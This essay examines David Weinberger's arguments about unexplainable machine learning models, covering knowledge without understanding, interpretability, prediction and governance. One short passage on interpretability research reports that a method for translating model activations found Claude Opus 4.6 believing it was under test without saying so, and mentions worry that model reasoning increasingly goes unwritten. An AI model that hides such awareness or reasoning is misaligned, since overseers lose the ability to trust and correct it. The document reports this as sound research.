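# David Weinberger on Machine Learning, Unexplainable Models and the Limits of Human Understanding

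## Who Weinberger is and what he means by an unexplainable model

David Weinberger is an American philosopher and writer on technology. Since about 2016 he has written mainly about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs take their behaviour from patterns in data rather than from rules that a person wrote. These programs, called machine learning models, filter spam, forecast the weather and help banks decide whom to lend to. Some of the most accurate models work in ways nobody can follow. Weinberger argues that such models can give people knowledge they cannot understand, and that the models' success is a sign that the world is too complex for human rules and theories. He also argues that society should govern these systems mainly by what their makers build them to achieve, and should require explanations only where they serve a purpose.

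### From philosophy to Google

Weinberger earned a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Toronto in 1979 and taught for the next seven years, six of them as an assistant professor at Stockton State College in New Jersey. His courses there included logic, the philosophy of science and an introduction to computing. In 1986 he joined Interleaf, a Massachusetts software company, as a marketing associate, and he rose to vice president and Chief Philosophical Officer. He then spent a year at Open Text, an early web search company, and ran his own marketing consultancy. He co-wrote *The Cluetrain Manifesto* (2000), a best-seller, with three others. He recalls on his home page, *In Light of Ai*, that the book tried to persuade businesses that the web was a social space, not a marketing tool.

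Weinberger became a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society, in 2004 and remains an affiliate. Since February 2024 he has also been a researcher at metaLAB, a Harvard group that works on technology in the arts and humanities. Enough people have mistaken him for a Harvard professor that he corrects the error in his blog's *Disclosure statement*. His Berkman Klein positions carried no salary.

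Google has paid Weinberger, which matters because he writes about how society should govern companies like Google. From June 2018 to June 2020 he was a part-time writer-in-residence with People + AI Research (PAIR), a machine learning research group there. He held a similar post in the Responsible Innovation group in the second half of 2021. He then wrote part-time for the Moral Imagination group from 2022 to 2024, and for a team working on transparency in 2024. In *Posts from inside Google*, Weinberger (2018) described the PAIR job as explaining machine learning to lay readers and reflecting in public on its implications, as "an outsider on the inside". In his disclosure statement, he says he tries not to let the PAIR job distort his vision, "but of course it does".

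Weinberger published his case for governing AI by its goals in January 2018, about five months before Google hired him, so the job cannot have prompted it. Much of his later work appeared while he held a Google post, including his book *Everyday Chaos* in May 2019 and an essay for the magazine *Aeon* in November 2021. *A Plea for Inexplicability* (Weinberger, 2023) also appeared during that time, in the journal *Sociologica*. It describes him as an "independent scholar", and its biographical note mentions time inside "large and small tech companies" without naming any. Readers should judge his arguments on their merits, but they should also know that Google was paying him when he wrote some of his work on regulation.

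### The books and essays

His interest in the limits of understanding is older than his interest in machine learning. In *Too Big to Know* (2012), he argues that as knowledge moves from paper to the internet, it takes on the character of its new medium, so disagreement becomes a permanent part of it. In *What Is the Future of Knowledge in the Internet Age*, a *Scientific American* interview from November 2011, he told Michael Moyer that he doubted a plan to build one computer model of the world's social, economic and ecological systems. He argued that nobody can gather all the relevant facts or tell in advance which will matter, and that very small differences in starting conditions can lead to very different outcomes. He put his hope in many competing models, built by people with different blind spots. When Moyer asked how anyone should choose between them, Weinberger considered letting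 a machine pick but called it unrealistic to trust the machine to get it right.

By 2017 he had become much more willing to rely on machines. A short blog post from that year, *Alien knowledge* (Weinberger, 2017), introduced his long *Wired* essay "Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand", about models that are sometimes more accurate than people and reach their results in ways people cannot follow. *Everyday Chaos* (2019) applied the idea to business and to how people think about the future. His 2023 *Sociologica* paper defends inexplicability, his word for what makes an event or output impossible for people to trace to its causes, which are too many and too entangled. In 2024 he turned to moral philosophy with a paper on AI and the ethics of care, and he has continued to write columns for the trade magazine *KMWorld*, including one in March 2026.

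A theme of Weinberger's later work is the value of particulars, individual cases with all their detail, as opposed to the general rules they fall under. In *AIs can help humans really see the world*, Weinberger (2025) listed the ideas he expected this shift of attention to unsettle, including free will, creativity, causality and "ultimately, reality itself". For a talk scheduled for 10 November 2026, Harvard Book Store published a description of his newest book, *Beautiful Particulars*, that contains nearly the same list. Massive Bookshop lists the book's publisher as MIT Press and its date as 3 November.

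### How a model learns to read a seven

All of this work rests on how machine learning models are made, which a small example can show. Suppose a post office wants a program that reads single handwritten digits. A programmer working in the traditional way would try to write rules, for instance that a 7 has a horizontal stroke at the top and a slanting stroke below it. These rules would soon misread some digits, because some people put a bar through their 7s, others curl the top, and a hastily written 1 can look much like a 7.

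A machine learning model starts from numbers instead. An image 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high becomes a list of 784 values, x₁ to x₇₈₄, each recording how much ink there is at one point. The simplest kind of model has one weight per pixel for each of the ten digits, and computes a score for each digit *k*:

score(*k*) = w(*k*,1)·x₁ + w(*k*,2)·x₂ + … + w(*k*,784)·x₇₈₄ + b(*k*)

Here b(*k*) is a constant. Ink at a pixel raises the digit's score if the weight for that pixel is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The output is the digit with the highest score.

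The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless until training corrects the weights in small steps. The developer supplies an image that a person has labelled "seven". The program converts the ten scores into ten probabilities that add up to one, then measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If "seven" received a probability of 0.30, the error is about 1.20; at 0.90 it would be about 0.11. The program then uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a slight change would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After many passes through tens of thousands of labelled images, the model can classify most digits correctly, including digits in handwriting it was not trained on.

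This simple model has 7,850 adjustable numbers, and a person can still learn something from them. If someone prints the weights for "zero" as a picture, a patch of negative values tends to appear in the middle, where ink counts against a zero. But the model makes a fair number of mistakes, so developers reduce them by putting layers of intermediate units between the pixels and the scores. Each unit adds up weighted values from the layer before it and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. With two layers of a thousand units each, the model has about 1.8 million adjustable numbers, and commercial models can be many thousands of times larger.

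At that size a person can no longer read the weights as reasons. A weight in the second layer multiplies the output of a unit that responds to some blend of hundreds of pixels, and there may be no word for that blend. The same unit affects the scores of all ten digits. If the developer retrains the model from a different random start, it will probably do about as well with quite different weights, so no one number stands for the top stroke of a seven. Someone could write out and check every multiplication for one image, and would then have a complete and correct record of how the model arrived at "seven" but know almost nothing about why.

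This is what Weinberger had in mind when he told Publishers Weekly in 2019 that machine learning is "not tied to a model simple enough for humans to understand". H2O's *Internet & Society* (2019), a course reader that includes his *Wired* essay, explains that what a model has learned is often in a form that people cannot read. People still influence how the model behaves by choosing the images, labelling them and deciding how large an error a misread seven should count as. Weinberger made a nine-part podcast with a Google developer about how many such decisions go into even a program that plays noughts and crosses.

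### Secret, technical and opaque

People call a system a "black box" for several reasons, and Weinberger's argument depends on only one of them.

Sometimes the owner keeps the system secret. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had consulted a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In April 2018 Weinberger blogged his notes on a talk by the researcher Ben Green, who said that trade secrecy had kept part of the algorithm hidden in that case, and that a human expert would have had to face cross-examination. But a secret formula isn't necessarily complex. It might be a short sum that a clerk could check, in which case a court order to disclose it would solve the problem.

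In other cases the information is available but most people lack the training to use it. Weinberger includes himself in this group. In the same series of posts he calls himself "deeply lacking the skills and knowledge of a computer scientist" and thanks the PAIR developers for their patience with his questions. A course can help, as can someone who explains the material well to non-specialists, which Google was paying Weinberger to do.

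The limit Weinberger describes seems to apply to trained developers as well as to people like him who lack their training. One of the Google PAIR products he wrote about, the What-If Tool, helps developers work out which factors are affecting a model's output. They would have little use for it if they could work this out from the weights alone. In the sense that matters for Weinberger, a model is opaque when people cannot follow its route from input to output, even with full access to it and ordinary expertise.

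In the 2025 essay, Weinberger gives a medical example. In 2022, researchers ran retinal scans through an AI system and found that the scans could predict heart attacks surprisingly well. "We don't know exactly why that is," he writes, "but the correlations are strong." People may be unable to trace how the model gets from a scan to a prediction, and they may also not know what biological link connects the retina to the heart. Closing one of these gaps in knowledge would not necessarily close the other, since a physiologist might discover the biological link while the model stayed as unreadable as before. Weinberger tends to treat the two together because he takes the model's opacity as a clue to the complexity of the world, but he needs a separate argument for that inference.

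Real systems often combine these obstacles. A bank's model can be both a trade secret and opaque, so a law that forces the bank to publish it will reveal millions of numbers without explaining its decisions. Confusion between the obstacles can also benefit a company, because a firm with a readable formula may find it convenient to let the public believe that nobody can understand AI.

### One refused loan

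People debating such systems use the words transparency, explanation and interpretability almost interchangeably, but a single loan application can show how they differ. A woman earns $48,000 a year, owes $9,000 on her credit cards and has been in her job for 14 months. The bank's model puts her risk of default at 23%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, so it turns her down.

Suppose first that the model is a scorecard. It starts everyone at 10%, adds one percentage point for each $1,000 of card debt and six points for less than two years in the current job, and subtracts two points for an income above $45,000. Anyone can work out that an applicant with $9,000 of card debt, less than two years in the job and an income above $45,000 gets 10 + 9 + 6 − 2 = 23%. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, and the scorecard is about as interpretable as a model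 can be. The word also refers to research that tries to make hard-to-understand models more interpretable.

Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a model of 1.8 million weights that also gives 23%. The bank could provide transparency, meaning access to the system's inner workings, by handing over the weights, the code and the training data, but the applicant would still not know why she had been refused. She wants an explanation, a human-readable account of which factors led to this particular output, and how.

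She may be able to get part of one without any transparency. Bank staff can run a counterfactual test, which means changing one input and watching whether the output changes. They enter her application again with $5,000 of card debt instead of $9,000, the risk comes out at 19%, and the loan is approved. She has learned something true and useful about her own case, but not how the model works, and the result may not apply to anyone else. On the scorecard, $4,000 less debt lowers every applicant's risk by four points. In the larger model, the effect of debt can depend on everything else in the file, so the same reduction might do nothing for a neighbour with the same income and debt but a different payment history.

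People at the bank chose the 20% limit, though, and can say why. Weinberger used a similar case in an interview with Publishers Weekly. He imagined a system that recommends a bank give home loans only to rich men, because rich men have more money. He said the bank does not have to accept that result, because it can set the system to allow more risk so that other borrowers can get loans. The bank can do this without understanding any of the system's weights, and Weinberger's proposals for governing AI start from that possibility.

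## Can we know what we do not understand?

In his 2017 *Wired* essay, "Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand", Weinberger asked whether an answer can count as knowledge when nobody can follow how a machine reached it. The designer Josh Clark (2017), in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*, a blog post with the same title, quoted several of its main passages. The argument in them has four steps:

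1. To know something, a person must hold a true belief and be able to explain and justify it. Weinberger traces this idea to Plato.
2. Some machine learning models give reliable answers, at times more accurate than any person's.
3. The justification for those answers lies in the workings of the models, which no person can follow.
4. So people must either do without the answers or accept that they can know things without understanding them.

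Weinberger took seriously the option of forswearing some types of knowledge. His examples were courts, which exclude some evidence because admitting it would encourage the police to gather it illegally, and research institutions, which stop some studies that might hurt their subjects. But a judge can exclude an illegally seized letter without doubting that it is genuine. These examples support leaving some opaque models unused where they would do harm, but they give no reason to deny that the models' answers are knowledge.

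Weinberger leaned toward accepting the machines' answers. "Knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it," he wrote in the opening section. He called the machines' kind of justification alien, but added that "'alien' doesn't mean 'wrong'", and that the machines might be closer to the truth than people could ever be. He was right that a strange method can still work, but accurate answers alone don't show that the machines are closer to the truth. In a discussion of the essay on the forum MetaFilter, a reader recalled an image-recognition network that recognized dumbbells only when an arm was present, because nearly all its training photographs of dumbbells included one. The network could have scored well on similar photographs and still been wrong about what a dumbbell is.

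### Knowledge outside the head

Weinberger separated knowing from understanding before he wrote about machine learning. In *To Know, but Not Understand* (2012), an excerpt from *Too Big to Know* that *The Atlantic* published that January, he contrasted the daily weather notes of Thomas Jefferson and George Washington with the continuous stream of data from satellites. He also recalled a 1963 letter to the journal *Science* in which Bernard Forscher of the Mayo Clinic complained that scientists were turning out facts like bricks, without regard to how they fitted together. *Link of the day* (2012), a blog post about the article, quotes the letter at length. Weinberger answered that computers could build useful models from these facts. The blog post *Knowing Without Understanding* (2012) summed up the result as "models, but not theories".

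In 2012 the obstacle was mostly the quantity of data. The article's introduction, which Durusau (2012) reposted in *To Know, but Not Understand*, described data too massive for any single brain to grasp. A network of scientists might still divide the work and together understand what none of them understood alone. By 2017 the obstacle was the model itself. Dividing the work helps much less with that, because people who each studied a small share of a neural network's weights would learn little worth telling one another.

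That October, Weinberger (2012) gave a simpler example in his *KMWorld* column, *Understanding big data vs. theory*. People knew that aspirin was good for headaches long before anyone knew how it worked, and the knowledge was still useful. The example also counts against his later argument. People who took aspirin in 1920 could not have explained what it did in the body, but they had an excellent reason to believe in it because their headaches went away.

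Five months after the *Wired* essay, Weinberger (2017) argued against representationalism in *Representing the world*. Representationalism is the view that to know the world is to have accurate representations of it in the mind. It makes opaque models seem troubling because it implies that a model too large for any mind can't add to what anybody knows. Weinberger preferred to think of knowledge as a way of responding to the world, often with the help of tools. He cited the Pragmatists, who saw truth as a tool that works rather than a picture, and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, who showed that a simple robot could explore like a cockroach with a few movement rules and no map.

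Weinberger's column makes it easier to accept that people can know things through a machine, but he does not explain which machines deserve their trust. A tool can respond well by luck, or only for a while. The column's main example from machine learning is also doubtful. Weinberger wrote that a system can read handwriting without what people would consider an internal picture of a letter. Yet the simple digit reader's weights for "zero" form a rough picture of a ring, and researchers have since found recognizable concepts inside much larger networks.

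### Reasons to trust an answer

Many philosophers think a person can know something without being able to explain it. According to reliabilism, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that dependably produces true beliefs. A child who sees a dog in the garden knows it is there, even though she cannot explain how vision works. If dependable eyesight is enough for the child to know this, a dependable model should be enough for a doctor to know a diagnosis, and the first step of Weinberger's argument is wrong.

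The best-known objection comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. The man comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Most people feel that he isn't justified in believing it. His hunches come from a reliable process, but as far as he can tell, they are no better than guesses.

The users of a good model are better placed than the clairvoyant, because they can test the model. A hospital can run it on 10,000 old scans, compare its predictions with what happened to the patients, and count the errors. Anyone can follow that count and dispute it. The test results are an ordinary justification for believing the predictions, and they lie outside the model. Someone who rejects reliabilism and thinks that people must be able to give reasons for what they know can therefore still accept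 the predictions. Weinberger went from claiming that nobody can follow how the model reached its answer to claiming that nobody can justify believing it, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

Testing does not settle whether a model's overall accuracy holds for a particular kind of patient. Suppose the model is right about 95% of the 10,000 patients. If 9,000 of them belong to one group and 1,000 to another, the model could be right 98% of the time in the larger group and only 68% in the smaller, since 8,820 + 680 = 9,500. A doctor who relies on the overall figure for a patient from the smaller group will trust the model far too much. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process behind a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and each description may pick out a process with a different reliability. More testing can help, but only if someone thinks to divide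 the patients in the right way.

Understanding a model is useful because it can reveal a weakness before the model fails. Another contributor to the MetaFilter discussion, who builds models of how people choose to travel, gave an example. The time and cost of a journey both rise with distance, so a program that optimizes only for fit may produce a model in which people dislike spending time but enjoy spending money. That model may predict today's journeys very well, but it will be badly wrong about a new toll road. An expert would notice the wrong sign at once in a model with a few readable numbers, but in a network of millions of weights the same mistake could go unnoticed until the road opened.

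### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

According to the essay's title, people will "never" understand what the machines know. One MetaFilter reader objected that Weinberger had shown only that nobody understood the models yet, and that the boxes were "varying shades of grey", not black. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford later tested a version of this objection with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

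Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not. At each layer of its network, AlphaZero turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a direction *v* in the space of these lists, and searched for the direction that would

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to the constraints that define the concept.

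Minimizing this sum pushes most of the entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The team then discarded concepts that it could not teach to another AI system or that added nothing to what human games already contained. For each remaining concept, it collected chess positions in which the concept mattered.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, took part in the experiment. They first tried to solve a set of positions unaided. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they tried new positions that drew on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

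| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions in all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

The percentages are based on 12 positions per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. Together the four solved 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, a rise from 25% to 46%. The fourth player solved just one more position after the lesson than before.

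In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a lasting weakness near the opponent's king. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained why it worked.

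This is encouraging, but the experiment was small and had no comparison group. Some of the improvement may have come from easier positions in the last stage, or from players learning to expect odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, and they describe one concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, because he found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards. Chess also suits this kind of teaching unusually well. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, so it can supply lines of play that a grandmaster knows how to read. A model that predicts heart attacks from retinal scans produces nothing similar for a doctor to study. The grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas without learning how its network computes them. This refutes the claim that people can never learn what such machines have learned, but it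 does not make the network easier to trace.

### Interpretability research in 2026

Researchers have been trying to trace the computation inside language models, the systems behind chatbots. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, long hoped to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they produce its behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had changed its priorities. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of detail. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had already reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

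*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer methods, which translates a model's internal activity into English. It trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes in words a list of numbers taken from inside the model under study, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal activity. When Anthropic's researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed their findings by other means.

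They needed to, because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description could contain enough clues to rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Even so, Lindsey sees a more urgent need for tools that look inside models, out of concern that more of the models' reasoning now happens without appearing in what they write.

Nine years after the essay, Weinberger is still right that nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, but he was wrong to treat understanding as all or nothing. A partial explanation can be enough to answer a particular question, such as whether a model has detected that it is being tested, even when most of its workings remain unexplained.

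### A proof too long to read

A recent result in mathematics separates justification from understanding more sharply than any of Weinberger's examples. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. At ten seconds a line, someone reading 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read it.

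Lean's core is a program called the kernel, which checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the real Riemann hypothesis, not an easier statement with the same name. They had also run the proof through several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, in case Lean's own kernel contained a mistake. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check that found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about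 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which also passed.

Weinberger wrote his essay nine years before this proof, so the comparison is not his. The proof resembles an opaque model in that nobody can hold it all in mind. But if every step of a proof is valid, the theorem is true, given the axioms, whereas someone who checks every multiplication in a digit reader learns only that the model really did output "seven", and the image may still show a one. Each step of the proof is also open to inspection, under rules that people wrote and can understand, so the original proof, though too long to survey, is not opaque in the way a network's weights are.

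Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but for now hardly anyone can say why. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the result as the least "digested" of three announced that day. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary mathematics, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

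Weinberger's conclusion holds in this case, since people have knowledge without understanding. Their knowledge is still justified, however, and few of them intend to give up on understanding. Two months earlier, after OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, had distinguished a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. They think a result with only a logical proof is an answer but not yet a solution. They accept that a formal proof secures certainty, but they disagree with Weinberger about whether mathematicians should settle for it. Mathematicians have a strong reason not to, because new ideas can help them solve other problems.

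Claude is an opaque model, but anyone deciding whether to believe the theorem can check the proof without understanding how Claude produced it. A doctor has no proof to check when a model predicts a heart attack from a retinal scan. She can wait to see what happens to the patient, but by then the prediction will be of little use. Or she can rely on the model's record with earlier patients and hope that this one is like them.

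## Prediction without general rules

A doctor who relies on a model's record with earlier patients is predicting without a theory of what causes heart attacks. In *Everyday Chaos*, Weinberger treats this as a break with the very old habit of predicting things by finding the laws behind them, measuring the few quantities those laws involve, and calculating the result. A machine learning model produces a prediction from a mass of detail, and nobody has to find a law first.

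### Weather with and without laws

Weinberger begins with the weather, returning to the daily notes that the American founders hoped would reveal, for instance, that early daffodils meant a wet summer. At the start of the twentieth century, the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather instead, using seven variables and Newtonian physics. This took so much arithmetic that the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent six weeks calculating a forecast by hand for a day that had already passed. The forecast, which he published in 1922, was badly wrong.

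Richardson's failed forecast is poor evidence for Weinberger's claim that too many things affect the weather for a few rules to capture. Richardson calculated that the air pressure would rise by 145 millibars in six hours, but it hardly changed. The Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch later reran the calculation and traced the error to the starting data, in which the winds and pressures were slightly out of balance. After Lynch smoothed the data, the same equations gave a sensible forecast.

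Recent forecasting supports Weinberger better. GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, contains no equations of motion, yet it beat the leading physics-based system on about 90% of the measures its developers tried. But Google DeepMind trained it on a reconstruction of 39 years of global weather, which the European forecasting centre had made by combining observations with a physics-based model. The physical laws in that model helped to fill in the winds over parts of the ocean where nobody was measuring them.

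Weinberger also cites chaos theory, which points to a separate difficulty. Even a system with one variable and one short rule can be unpredictable. One such rule repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, and after about 20 steps their values are unrelated. A machine learning model can help when many factors matter at once, but it cannot make up for starting conditions that were measured too imprecisely.

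### Deep Patient

Weinberger's main medical example is Deep Patient, which Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) built from the records of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. For each of about 700,000 patients, they made a list of 41,072 entries covering diagnoses, drugs, procedures, laboratory tests and the topics of doctors' notes. They blanked out a random part of each list and trained a neural network to fill it in. To restore a missing diabetes diagnosis, the network had to use whatever else in a record tends to go with diabetes, which no doctor had specified. Three layers trained this way reduced each patient's list to 500 numbers.

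The team then used the records of 200,000 other patients to train a separate program for each of 78 diseases. Each program turned a patient's 500 numbers into a probability of that disease. For the final test, the team used the records of 76,214 patients up to the end of 2013 to predict each patient's new diagnoses in 2014. The programs predicted better from Deep Patient's numbers than from the raw records or from records compressed in any of four simpler ways. Severe diabetes, schizophrenia and several cancers were among the diseases Deep Patient predicted best.

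A 2018 review, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, puts Deep Patient's accuracy at over 90%, but high accuracy is easy to reach when a disease is rare. If 3% of patients develop a disease in a given year, a program that always answers "no" is right about 97% of them. A better measure is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who does not. On this measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, Deep Patient averaged 0.773, compared with 0.659 for predictions made from the raw records.

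Weinberger also cites a Google project on the records of 216,221 hospital patients. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* reports that the model scored 0.93 to 0.94 when predicting deaths in hospital but only 0.75 to 0.76 when predicting unplanned readmissions within 30 days. Both predictions used the same records, so the model's score evidently depends a lot on what it has to predict.

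Deep Patient compressed more than 41,000 numbers for each patient into 500. Weinberger mistakenly describes those 500 as the factors it looked at. The mistake matters because he also argues that deep learning no longer has to simplify the world as human theories do. A narrower claim, that Deep Patient greatly simplified its data but into numbers no doctor can read, is more defensible.

### Testing instead of forecasting

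Weinberger compares machine learning with A/B testing, which web companies use to choose between two versions of a page. Software shows each visitor one version at random and counts the clicks. Suppose 300 of 10,000 visitors click a green button and 360 of another 10,000 click a red one. If colour made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than 2% of the time, so the company switches to red. The company still doesn't know why red works, and the result may not hold on another page.

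The company chose at random who saw which button, so it has good evidence that the colour caused the extra clicks. The hospital records a model learns from don't provide such evidence about treatments, because doctors decided who got which treatment for reasons that may also have affected the outcome.

Weinberger calls the wider strategy unanticipation, which means succeeding without first predicting what people will need. Henry Ford decided in advance what buyers wanted, and sold 15 million Model Ts in the almost 20 years before he introduced a new model, as Weinberger noted in a 2014 column for KMWorld. A software company today can release a "minimum viable product", the smallest version that anyone would use, and let customers' behaviour guide what it builds next. This works well for products that a company can change cheaply after release, but poorly for something like a bridge.

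### The world as a black box

Weinberger then spent a couple of years on an essay about what the success of these models implies, which Aeon published in November 2021 as *Our world is a black box*. He imagines DeepMetab, a model that predicts the human body's responses so well that it becomes the most important source of medical knowledge, although nobody can follow its workings. Weinberger prefers to conclude that such models work because they are better than people at reading the world, and that the world is "the real black box". The alternative is to accept their inexplicability in exchange for useful predictions.

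Weinberger accepts that there are laws. The laws of physics govern every car in a motorway pile-up, but nobody can use them to work out why one car escapes with a bent fender while another catches fire. Even for a falling coin, an exact prediction would have to account for the pigeons stirring the air and the pull of distant stars. In his 2023 paper in *Sociologica*, Weinberger calls everyday life the "Kingdom of Accidents". He points out that people can predict to within minutes when a probe will pass Pluto but cannot say why the restaurant has run out of eggplant parmigiana.

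The paper describes three ways in which a model's generalizations differ from traditional ones. People can understand the statement that smoking causes lung cancer, it holds for patients in many countries, and a doctor can apply it to a patient without a computer. What a model has learned from a hospital's records may make no sense to anyone, may hold nowhere else, and can be used only by running the model. In the *Aeon* essay, Weinberger imagines a pattern of veins in the eye that signals arthritis only if 50 other factors have particular values. He calls such generalizations "a triumph of the particular", though a hospital that buys a model trained on another hospital's patients may consider this narrowness a defect.

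In his blog post *Dust Rising*, Weinberger wrote that he had little sense of whether he had got the essay's ideas right, and that none of the dozen or so people who read drafts entirely agreed with it.

### From particulars to ethics

In his 2024 paper on AI and the ethics of care, Weinberger extended the argument to morality. The ethics of care is a school of feminist philosophy that grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's 1982 book *In a Different Voice*. Its adherents distrust universal moral rules and start from caring relationships, such as a mother's with her child, and the needs of particular people. Weinberger's example is five friends sharing a restaurant bill. Splitting it equally seems fair until one of them turns out to be short of money. Another is a billionaire who could quietly pay, but the poorer friend might be too proud to accept, and may also have ordered expensive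 truffles. Whatever they decide will be little help to a different group of friends.

Weinberger thinks that people who get used to machines that succeed by using particulars may come to respect particulars in moral life too. He grants that machine learning itself cares about nothing, and one of his examples weakens the parallel between using details about people and caring about them. Designers could use machine learning to plan bus routes that cut the average journey time but mostly benefit the richer parts of town. The model would use data on every street and stop, but the routes would still put a lower average ahead of some passengers' needs.

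His 2026 columns in KMWorld apply the idea to knowledge and to things in general. "A Glorious Victory for KM!", from May, describes knowledge as a set of relationships among truths rather than a stock of separate true statements. "The Meaning of 'A Thing'", which the magazine dates to 11 November 2026, announces the book *Beautiful Particulars* and recommends thinking of AI as a way in which differences among things determine what they are. The magazine's index gives no author for either column, but both are almost certainly Weinberger's. *Beautiful Particulars* is his book, and Garfield, in *Lucidea's Lens*, names him as the writer of the magazine's regular column on knowledge.

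The emphasis on difference is one-sided. A digit-recognition model uses differences to tell a 7 from a 1, but it can recognize a new 7 only because sevens have features in common.

### Does a complex model mean a complex world?

Weinberger's central inference starts from the fact that a model works. He takes this to mean that it must have found something true, and because what it has found is too complex to explain, he concludes that "it's the world that's so complex".

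Two examples in Weinberger's own book are evidence against this. In 1593 Antonio Santucci finished an armillary, a set of geared rings six and a half feet tall that showed where the planets would appear on any night. Because he put the Earth at the centre and assumed that everything in the heavens moves in circles, he had to add small gears turning on larger ones to get the planets' positions right. Weinberger calls it a successful working model of a badly mistaken theory. Its complexity came from the mistake, since ellipses around the sun describe the same motions far more simply. Lord Kelvin's 1867 method for predicting tides also worked, although it relied on imaginary suns and moons.

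Neural networks can also make a simple rule look complicated. In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The rule takes one line to state, but the network's weights looked meaningless. After much work, the researchers found that the network converted the numbers into sines and cosines and combined them using identities from school trigonometry.

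Weinberger allows for such cases. He writes that something can be inexplicable simply because nobody has yet found the explanation, and he claims only that a model's complexity *sometimes* reflects the world's. An opaque model's success therefore cannot show whether its complexity reflects the world's, but comparing it with a readable model can help. The credit-scoring company FICO told him that it had tested machine learning against its own hand-built models and found no significant difference, so in credit scoring the extra complexity seems to come from the method. In other fields the comparison favours Weinberger. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognizing faces or translating French and never came close to what opaque models now do, so it is reasonable to conclude that faces and French really are that complicated.

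### The asthma rule

People can badly misjudge what a pattern means even when a model has found a real one. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 on the measure described above, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method with one readable weight per factor. But a third system, which produced rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

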